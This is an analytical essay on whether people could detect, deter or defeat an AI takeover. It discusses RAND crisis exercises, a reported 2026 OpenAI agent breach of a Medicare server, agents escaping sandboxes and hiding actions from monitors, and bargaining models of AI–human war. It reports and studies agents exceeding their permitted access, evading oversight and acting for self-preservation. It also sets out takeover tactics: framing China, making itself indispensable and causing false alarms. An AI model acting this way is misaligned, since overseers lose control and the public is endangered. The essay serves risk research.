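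Buterin's condition about local control is meant to keep an AI from gaining control of the American and Chinese armed forces, which it could otherwise send against France. He is unsure whether the condition will be met, and thinks it depends on whether governments choose local and open systems or all rely on one supplier. Finnveden doubts that police forces with their own AI could resist a national army. Better filters, code and advisers could help keep the leading AI from gaining control of the factories and the army. Once it had them, the defenders would need comparable industrial capacity, which takes far longer to build than any of Buterin's defences.

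## Would people notice in time and act together?

Defenders have the best chance if they act before an AI controls factories or an army. To do so, they have to detect hostile action, attribute it to an AI, agree on a response and carry it out. If each step took ten days, the defenders would need 40 days in total, ten more than an AI that could make itself safe from shutdown in 30 days.

### A common enemy

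The main reason for optimism is that nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover. In a civil war, some people expect to gain if the rebels win, but an AI that meant to kill or subjugate everyone would have few human supporters once people knew its aims. Governments, companies and ordinary citizens would all have a reason to help stop it, and they might start to resist as suddenly as the AI attacked.

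In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could use them to stop a takeover early, since civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and still break out quickly. In his scenario, AIs cause scattered trouble that is never bad enough to make the world stop using them. Some then obtain buildings and servers through human allies, who legally own them. People can see that these AIs are gathering resources and sometimes behaving badly, but can't tell how large the threat is. Governments may also hesitate to attack these sites because the AIs could do a lot of damage in return, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

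Harmless explanations could keep people uncertain for a long time. Suppose officials think there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular AI is hostile. It breaks into a computer system, which they would expect from 90 per cent of hostile AIs but also from 30 per cent of AIs that are merely overeager to finish a task. The chance that it is hostile rises to only about 3 per cent. Three such break-ins, if each counted as independent evidence, would raise it to 21 per cent. A careful hostile AI might break into fewer systems than an overeager one, which would make officials less suspicious of it.

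### Finding out who attacked

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran to explore how the American government might respond to a rogue AI. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had spread through the world's computer systems and were taking over factories.

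The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, since the United States would be mobilising against the country whose help it needed. A hostile AI could exploit this by planting evidence against China, or by attacking when the two countries were already close to war.

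Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, so a government could begin them before identifying the attacker. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous drones and robots.

The exercises are better evidence about why attribution matters than about how long attribution would take, because the organisers told participants the answer in the second round. Each exercise lasted only two hours, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts; the other 17 were current or former officials. Real leaders would have more information and more time, but they would face pressure from the public, allies and companies.

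*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found problems that would arise before anyone tried to assign blame. There was no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Without an agreed threshold, officials could spend the first days of a crisis arguing about whether the situation was an emergency.

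### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

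The agent got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access to the server. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he also said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

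| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
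| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Detection took far longer than any other step. The government's systems missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would look into why. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing records of billions of agent runs, a review it had started after the attack on Hugging Face. It had also failed to notice that attack for about a week, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

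Attribution was comparatively easy because OpenAI had a record of what its own agent had done. Investigators would have no such record of an AI that had escaped to computers outside its developer's control. Even though the company responsible sent a clear report, the warning went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office.

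The delay partly reflects how little harm the agent did. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the website as an old system, separate from Medicare. Officials would react much faster to a failing power grid. But an AI preparing a takeover might start with this sort of neglected server and do nothing alarming until it was ready.

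The agent was looking for statistics and had no plan to seize power, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how well a hostile AI would hide. A hostile AI would have more reason to erase its traces, but it would also have to do many more things that somebody might notice, such as acquiring money, computers and human helpers.

The Australian government responded in November by promising a law that would make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. Disclosure had been voluntary until then, and OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also plans a regulator to oversee security controls, test models and impose penalties. It does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

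A reporting duty would mainly shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It could do little about the 54 days before that, when the company either did not know about the breach or had not recorded it. Better monitoring would help, but it would have to work even if the agents being monitored tried to evade it. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

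### Who would agree to stop?

Developers halted some of their work in 2026 without a law forcing them to. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, to strengthen and test its research environments. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

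OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

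The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work soon after a warning. But each company decided for itself when the danger had passed, and most of what it immediately lost was time on its own research. A company would lose much more by switching off models that millions of customers relied on. If only one company did so, its customers could move to a competitor, which might be running an AI with the same fault.

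Governments were slower to make binding commitments. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and oversight by company boards. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an arrangement that relies on the companies' cooperation. A company could ignore the accord in an emergency without breaking any law.

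The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and planned their next exchange by November. The channel could help with the dilemma in RAND's exercises, because an American president could ask within hours whether China was under attack too. A denial alone would prove little, since China would deny responsibility even if it were guilty. Each side would have to give the other evidence it could check, such as network records or a captured copy of the AI, and this might reveal weaknesses in the systems of the side sharing it.

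There are some signs of planning within each country. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In early 2025, RAND surveyed 24 American experts on ways to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes. They became more sceptical over three rounds of questions, and RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concludes that comprehensive federal action is unlikely soon. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some minds since then, but the accord signed after them was still voluntary.

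*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum essay, raises the question of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. The United Nations Security Council can declare a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Countries could act without the council, though they would have to persuade one another separately while the AI spread.

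None of the incidents in 2026 tested whether rival governments could agree, because no government had much reason to protect the agents. Australia and the United States are allies, and OpenAI itself reported the Medicare breach. A government that relied on an AI for its air defences would have far more to lose by switching it off. If an enemy warned that the AI was hostile, the government might suspect a trick to leave it defenceless. States have often failed to unite even against a danger they could all see, and here they might not agree that the danger was real.

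### What emergency responders could switch off

The least disruptive response is for a developer to switch off a model on computers it controls. Customers lose the service, but almost everything else continues. If the AI has taken over part of a data centre, the owner can cut the power, which also stops every other customer's work there. Disconnecting whole networks could contain an AI that had spread further, but would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical care.

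An accident in July 2024 gave some idea of the disruption a shutdown could cause. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though the internet kept working and CrowdStrike released a fix within hours. A deliberate shutdown could affect far more machines, and responders could not safely reverse it until they had removed the AI.

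Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to shut down only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems, but thought the American government had little ability to do so. Smith and colleagues report that participants did not know which infrastructure was most at risk. Private companies own much of it, and many robots come from foreign manufacturers. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into machines, because a compromised system might ignore a command sent over a network. In two of the exercises, participants also discussed the risks such switches would pose to security and civil rights. A government that could remotely switch off millions of private devices could use that power against its opponents, and a hacker might gain control of it.

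Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Because control might be impossible to regain, he argues for investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. Waiting to see which kind of emergency occurs would be a mistake, because backup power, manual controls and separate communications take years to install.

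RAND has also studied what governments could do if an AI had already spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three extreme measures:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable water pumps, hospitals and the equipment people needed to recover.
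- **A global internet shutdown.** This would stop copies of the AI from communicating or spreading over the internet, but would also make it harder for responders to coordinate. Thousands of separate network operators would have to take part.
- **A specialised AI.** Governments could release a program designed to find the rogue AI and remove it or deny it computing power. This might do less physical damage, but the program could disrupt ordinary computers, and the rogue AI might deceive it or turn it against its makers.

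Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND concluded that none of the three measures was a reliable solution and that all of them risked severely harming the people they were meant to protect. These measures are for an emergency in which less drastic ones have failed, so their weaknesses do not mean that an early shutdown would fail. The weaknesses make early detection more valuable, because a government that acts while the AI is in a few known data centres may never need these measures.

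Acting early also means acting on weak evidence. Suppose a week-long shutdown costs $20 billion and would prevent $10 trillion of damage if the AI were hostile. The shutdown is worth its cost if the chance of hostility is above 0.2 per cent. But suspicions that weak could arise many times a year, and responding to 20 of them would cost $400 billion. After several false alarms, officials might wait for stronger evidence, and a hostile AI could cause false alarms to make them wait.

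An incomplete shutdown may only delay an AI. If responders removed 99 per cent of its copies and the rest doubled every week, it would have as many copies as before in less than seven weeks. It could grow that quickly only if it found enough suitable chips, so responders would also need to guard the large data centres that were still running.

Shutting down AI will do more harm as more essential services come to depend on it. An AI planning a takeover could increase that harm by making itself indispensable to hospitals, power companies and armies. Officials would be more willing to switch off a suspicious AI if manual backups could keep patients treated and the power on.

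## Would poor odds keep an AI from attacking?

Rival developers, armies and emergency plans could protect people without a fight if they convinced a hostile AI that an attack would fail. Whether an AI with poor odds would hold back depends on how much it could lose by fighting and how much it could get without fighting.

### A bargain both sides prefer to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so they usually have a reason to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses the bargaining model of war to examine why they sometimes fail to. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to people and AIs of roughly human-level power.

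Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 in total. The AI has a chance *p* of winning all of it, and whoever won, the AI would lose *a* and people would lose *h* from the fighting itself. On average, the AI would get *p* − *a* from a war, and people would get 1 − *p* − *h*. Any peaceful division that gives the AI more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *h* is better for both than war.

If *p* is 0.10, *a* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.15, the AI can expect 0.05 from war and people can expect 0.75. The war destroys the other 0.20. Both sides would prefer any settlement that gives the AI between 0.05 and 0.25 to war. If they agreed on 0.10, the AI would get twice what it expects from fighting, and people would keep 0.90. In the AI Futures Project's story, AIs with the same 10 per cent chance of winning get three quarters of space. In this model, people should accept that only if *h* is at least 0.65.

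If strong rivals reduce the AI's chance of winning to 0.02, the range runs from −0.03 to 0.17. Because the lower end is negative, the AI would rather get nothing than fight. People might still offer it something as a precaution, but it could not credibly threaten to attack them.

If people offer nothing, the AI should avoid war whenever *p* is less than *a*. In the model, *a* is a share of the prize, so, as Fearon notes, costs count for more when the two sides have little to gain. They count for less when the prize is very large, as it would be for an AI that wanted to control the whole future. Such an AI might value everything it has now at only 0.001 of the prize, and then even a 2 per cent chance of winning would be worth taking.

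Goldstein uses a slightly different version, in which war destroys part of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, its expected gain from fighting is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 per cent of the prize. The expected gain can never be negative, because the loser loses nothing except the prize. An AI that got nothing from peace would therefore fight at any odds, and people would have to offer it at least that much to prevent a war. This version is more realistic for an AI with nothing to lose, and Fearon's for one that already has something it values.

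Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people, since they would lose little by fighting. A reader of his online summary, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, objected that a dangerous AI might be like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. People couldn't make a deal with such an AI, but poor odds could still discourage it from attacking if it compared the likely results of its plans.

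### Hidden strength

Disagreement about who would win can make a deal impossible. Suppose people think the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning, but the AI thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. With the costs in the first example, the AI wants at least 0.35 and people will offer at most 0.25. No deal is possible if the AI's estimate exceeds people's by at least *a* + *h*, which is 20 percentage points here.

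The two sides may struggle to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. Fearon points out that each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. An AI also might not be able to prove its strength without losing it. If it showed people how it could break into the power grid, they would fix the flaw.

Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about their odds in a war more than two states would. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI, its plans are hard to inspect, and it could behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may refuse to believe that an AI could fight them, and a side that is certain of winning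 has no reason to offer the other anything.

Fearon would not count all of these as reasons for rational opponents to fight, because fully rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate. But real governments make mistakes, and a new AI with an untested plan might too.

Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances. A secret defence might defeat an attack, but it cannot discourage an AI that does not know about it. Governments would therefore have to reveal some of their defences, even though this would help an attacker look for weaknesses. Having several developers could make the AI's strength easier to judge, because people could test comparable models from other companies.

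### Shifting power

Even if both sides agree on the odds today, they may expect the odds to change. Suppose there is a prize of 1 this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year gets both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.10 this year and 0.60 next year, and the losses from war are the same as before.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.90 × 2 − 0.15, or 1.65. If they wait, they can at best keep all of this year's prize and give the AI the least it will accept next year, which is 0.60 − 0.05, or 0.55. That leaves them with 1.45, so they do better by trying to destroy the AI now.

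Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took nothing this year and only 0.30 next year. People would get 1.70, and the AI would get twice what it could expect from a war now. But by next year the AI would be strong enough to demand at least 0.55, so people cannot rely on its promise to take only 0.30. If its chance of winning were going to rise to only 0.40 or less, people would do at least as well by waiting. Powell (2006) similarly concludes that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail.

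Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. An AI that expected people to attack before it grew stronger might strike first.

He also thinks some compromises would shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, while one that people allowed to improve itself would be stronger. He compares this to the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where holding the high ground gave either side a military advantage.

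Rivals could reduce this danger, because *p* depends on how strong the AI is compared with its opponents. If loyal AIs improved just as fast, *p* might hardly change even as all of them became far more capable. But an AI falling behind its rivals might attack early, as in titotal's model.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In the 2025 discussion of Kokotajlo's response to Buterin, a commenter called Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence. They could neither check nor enforce its promises, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis also argued that asking it for tools to check its honesty would not help, because it would make tools that did not work. Even if a tool came with a mathematical proof, the AI might exploit a bug in the proof-checking software or a weakness in how people understood the proof.

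Rival AIs could help by inspecting the tools. If four AIs each had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden flaw, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one found it. The chance would be lower if the AIs had been trained in similar ways, and a misaligned AI might find the flaw and not report it.

Rivals could also give the AI a reason to keep a deal with people. Suppose the deal gives the AI 0.10. If rivals keep its chance of winning at 0.02, it can expect −0.03 from fighting, so it does better by keeping the deal. If its chance rises to 0.90, it can expect 0.85 and does better by breaking it. People therefore don't have to trust the AI, but the deal will last only as long as the balance of power does. Ruthenis's objection is strongest when one superintelligence has no equals.

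An AI might have just as much reason to doubt people's promises. Finnveden pointed out that a few individuals would struggle to give AIs either legal rights that later governments could not take away or weapons that would deter people from cheating them.

Goldstein also worries that the two sides could not agree to limit a war once it started. He illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too.

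States often base that judgement on limits everyone recognises, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein proposes several remedies:

- **For hidden strength,** developers could create better tests of military abilities, study how models work, and run war games.
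- **For shifting power,** governments could limit how fast AI improves and how much AI helps to improve it.
- **For unlimited war,** governments could separate civilian AIs from military ones, or publish lists matching each human city to a group of computers that they would destroy in return. They could even give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica.
- **To make peace more attractive,** they could give AIs property rights, trade with them, and let them take part in democratic politics.

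Some of these remedies could backfire. A territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a safer place to prepare. If having the territory raised the AI's losses from fighting by 0.05 and its chance of winning by 0.10, an attack would become more attractive. Goldstein also wants developers to build AIs in many different ways, so that they find it hard to join forces. An AI state might undo this by giving them institutions for cooperating. Trade seems safer, though an AI could spend its earnings on computers or human helpers.

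### What a selfish superintelligence might leave people

Goldstein's model does not apply to an AI so strong that it would lose almost nothing in a war. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, examines whether such an AI would still have reasons to hold back. He assumes that the AI cares nothing for people but wants something they own, such as zinc for making paperclips, and then removes people's protections one at a time.

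| Protection | What the AI does | What the protection requires |
|---|---|---|
| Government sanctions | Buys the zinc | Sanctions cost people less than the theft would |
| Rival superintelligences | Takes part of the zinc | People can move production to a rival's area, and the AI is patient |
| The AI's lasting stake in human output | Taxes people | The AI is patient |
| People's ability to stop producing | Pays in advance | The AI is willing to wait for delivery |

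Patience matters because the AI has to choose between one large theft and a steady income. Suppose it could take 100 units of zinc this year but only 10 a year after that, because people would flee or have little reason to work. Or it could take 40 every year. Let δ be the value it places on a unit next year compared with a unit this year. In Thompson's formula, it chooses the steady income if δ × (100 − 10) is at least 100 − 40, so δ must be at least two thirds.

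Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers hope that AIs with only short-term goals would be less likely to seek power, but Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful, it would have more reason to take everything at once. Even an AI with long-term goals has little reason to wait if it doesn't expect to last. In the example, it would take everything this year if it thought it had more than a one-in-three chance each year of permanently losing access to the zinc.

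Rivals protect people only if the rivals do not collude and people can move their production. People can take their labor and money across a border, but not a mine or power station.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no future income to protect. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is little worth stealing, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. But this case leaves out forced labour, since the AI could threaten people until they produced the zinc.

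In a separate discussion of slavery, Thompson argues that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, education and healthcare if that increased their output. He concludes that an AI would take everything only if sanctions and escape both failed and the AI was also impatient.

That conclusion is less reassuring if a single change could remove several protections at once. Once sanctions fail, the protections in the table depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people, even if it were better at it, to save its computing power for harder problems (economists call this comparative advantage).

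But people also need land, food and energy. Suppose workers at a site produce 10 units of zinc a year and need the equivalent of six to live on, so the AI can take four. If robots could produce 12 units at the same site and needed the equivalent of one for maintenance, the AI would get 11 by replacing the workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of keeping them. A patient AI could be especially dangerous here because it would be willing to spend years building the robots.

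Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

An AI that taxed the whole world by force would have carried out a military takeover, although people might survive it. That part of Thompson's model therefore helps more to predict how an AI would treat people after winning than whether it would attack. Sanctions and rivals matter more for preventing an attack, and both require someone strong enough to resist the AI or offer people a way out.

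### When low odds do not deter

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on its chance of success, how much it values the power, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without the power. It may also dislike some of the steps, such as lying or killing. An AI that could take over easily in many ways could ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it did not object to, but strong rivals would make both harder.

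Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values peace at 20, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If it expects its developer to replace it soon, it may value peace at only 1, and then any chance above 1 per cent is enough. If it expects to lose everything whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back.

Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might attack people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. Developers could reduce this danger by promising to store old models instead of deleting them. That might satisfy an AI that only wanted to survive, but not one that wanted to do something in the world, because it couldn't act while stored. Such an AI might try to escape before trying to conquer anyone,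 because escape would probably have much better odds.

An AI might also prefer a small chance of taking everything to a guaranteed share. Fearon assumes that leaders dislike such gambles, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. A state leader has usually spent years gaining power and wants to keep it, but a new AI may have no such history. If its goal were to ensure that nobody could ever change it, for example, it might regard anything less than complete control as failure.

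An AI with this kind of preference might reject even a generous offer. Suppose it values a share of the world at the square of its size. A guaranteed tenth is worth 0.01 to it and a 2 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.02, so it would prefer the gamble if failing meant losing only the guaranteed tenth. An AI that valued a share at the square root of its size would value the guaranteed tenth at about 0.32 and would much prefer the offer.

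Having many developers may reduce each AI's chance of winning, but it also gives people more AIs to deter. If 2 per cent of misaligned AIs would attack whatever the odds, and their goals were independent, a group of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such AI. People would then have to defeat its attack, because poor odds would not deter it.

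## If a military takeover is hard, how much does the total risk fall?

Even if people could defeat every armed attack by AI, they could still lose control of their future without a fight. Making a military takeover difficult therefore removes only part of the risk, and a world with many rival developers has its own dangers.

### Losing power without a war

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that people could lose all their power even if no single AI came to dominate the world. Humans compete with one another constantly, and no one person, company or government rules the earth, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. Many AIs of similar strength could likewise compete for land, energy and influence while people had little to bargain with. Carlsmith thinks people's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power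 in ways nobody intended and controlled most scientific and economic growth.

He considers the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AIs and what to let them run.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AIs never coordinated to seek power. In its account, economies and governments mostly serve people today because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Most people have money to spend because companies need their work, and that spending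 gives companies a reason to make what people want.

AI could break this connection gradually by replacing people in one job after another. Once AI makes better and faster decisions than managers, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them even easier to replace. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Those companies can also spend their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions people would use to resist.

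People might not notice the loss if they were getting richer. Suppose they receive 90 units of income in an economy of 100, and twenty years later 180 units in an economy of 2,000. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 90 to 9 per cent, and AI-run businesses can outbid them for anything scarce. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsher version in which those scarce things include land and energy, and people can no longer afford to live.

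Armed forces could also come to depend on AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a country that removed AI from its military would be outmatched, so its government would have to keep relying on AI. Control would pass to AI through many small decisions, each of which saved time or money.

Better interceptors and cyber defences would do little against gradual loss of control, because there would be no attack to stop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as a risk involving many AIs and no single defining event. The paper suggests mostly social remedies, such as managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

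Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict. They include feedback that speeds up people's loss of power but none that slows it down. Societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would still have votes, and politicians would compete for those votes.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that people's economic, political and cultural power would all weaken together, which explains how resistance could fail but not how likely it is to fail. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them, so much depends on whether they act before AI can replace them. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, because he thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could set off major social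 conflict.

### A worked illustration

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He describes his estimate as highly unstable. The estimate covers peaceful routes to power as well as violent ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk of an AI takeover is 10 per cent and that three tenths of this risk comes from takeover by force. Force then accounts for 3 percentage points and everything else for 7. Halving the risk from force would reduce the total to 8.5 per cent, and removing it would reduce the total to 7 per cent.

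The total risk falls less if an AI that cannot win by force tries another route. It might spend 20 years making itself useful, and Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by selling valuable goods and services. If half of the AIs stopped by better defences still succeeded in some other way, the total risk would fall only to 9.25 per cent.

| Share of the 10 per cent that runs through force | Total after halving the military part | Total if half of the blocked takeovers succeed another way |
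|---|---|---|
| Three tenths | 8.5% | 9.25% |
| Six tenths | 7% | 8.5% |
| Nine tenths | 5.5% | 7.75% |

Much of the disagreement about how reassuring military defences are may therefore come from different guesses about the first column. Those guesses also depend on how people classify cases that involve both persuasion and force, such as an AI that persuades a government to put it in charge of the army and then threatens everyone else.

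The simple sum could also understate the benefit of good defences. An AI that has gained wealth and influence may still need force to keep them once people object. If better defences let people recover from a tenth of the non-military takeovers, that part of the risk would fall from 7 to 6.3 per cent and the total to 7.8 per cent.

But if a military takeover is hard because there are many developers, the dangers of having many developers count against the reduction in risk. In the first row of the table, a rise of just over a fifth in the non-military part of the risk would cancel that reduction.

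### What rivalry adds

A close race leaves less time for safety work, and Carlsmith describes how the pressure can escalate. One developer cuts its testing to keep up, the others cut theirs in response, and each has to accept more risk or drop out. Carlsmith also compares an early release to carbon emissions, because the developer keeps the profit while everyone shares the harm if the AI escapes control.

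He adds that competition does not always ruin safety. Drug companies also compete, but regulation and legal liability keep their safety standards fairly high. American AI companies face much less regulation and liability.

A larger group of developers is also more likely to include one that is careless, overconfident or willing to gamble. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only a few companies are near the frontier now, so the survey's count overstates how many projects could build a dangerous AI soon. It will become a better guide if training gets much cheaper.

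Wider access to advanced AI lets more people misuse it. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with a capable AI could make an engineered disease. They also point out that power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws. Such an attack would not be an AI takeover, so it is not in the 10 per cent above, but anyone comparing one developer with many should count it. The laboratory trial with novices did not test skilled groups or recent models, so it is weak evidence against the fear of an engineered disease.

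Rivalry between countries can also lead to preventive war, in which one side attacks because it expects the other to become too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack happened.

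Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, start a war, or lose control of its own AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but both countries would lose if the third happened. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make the two countries less willing to work together on safety research. It could also push them to automate nuclear decisions and make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

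Leaders might knowingly accept such dangers if they thought defeat would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials could tolerate a chance of losing control above 10 per cent. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is more than 30,000 times lower.

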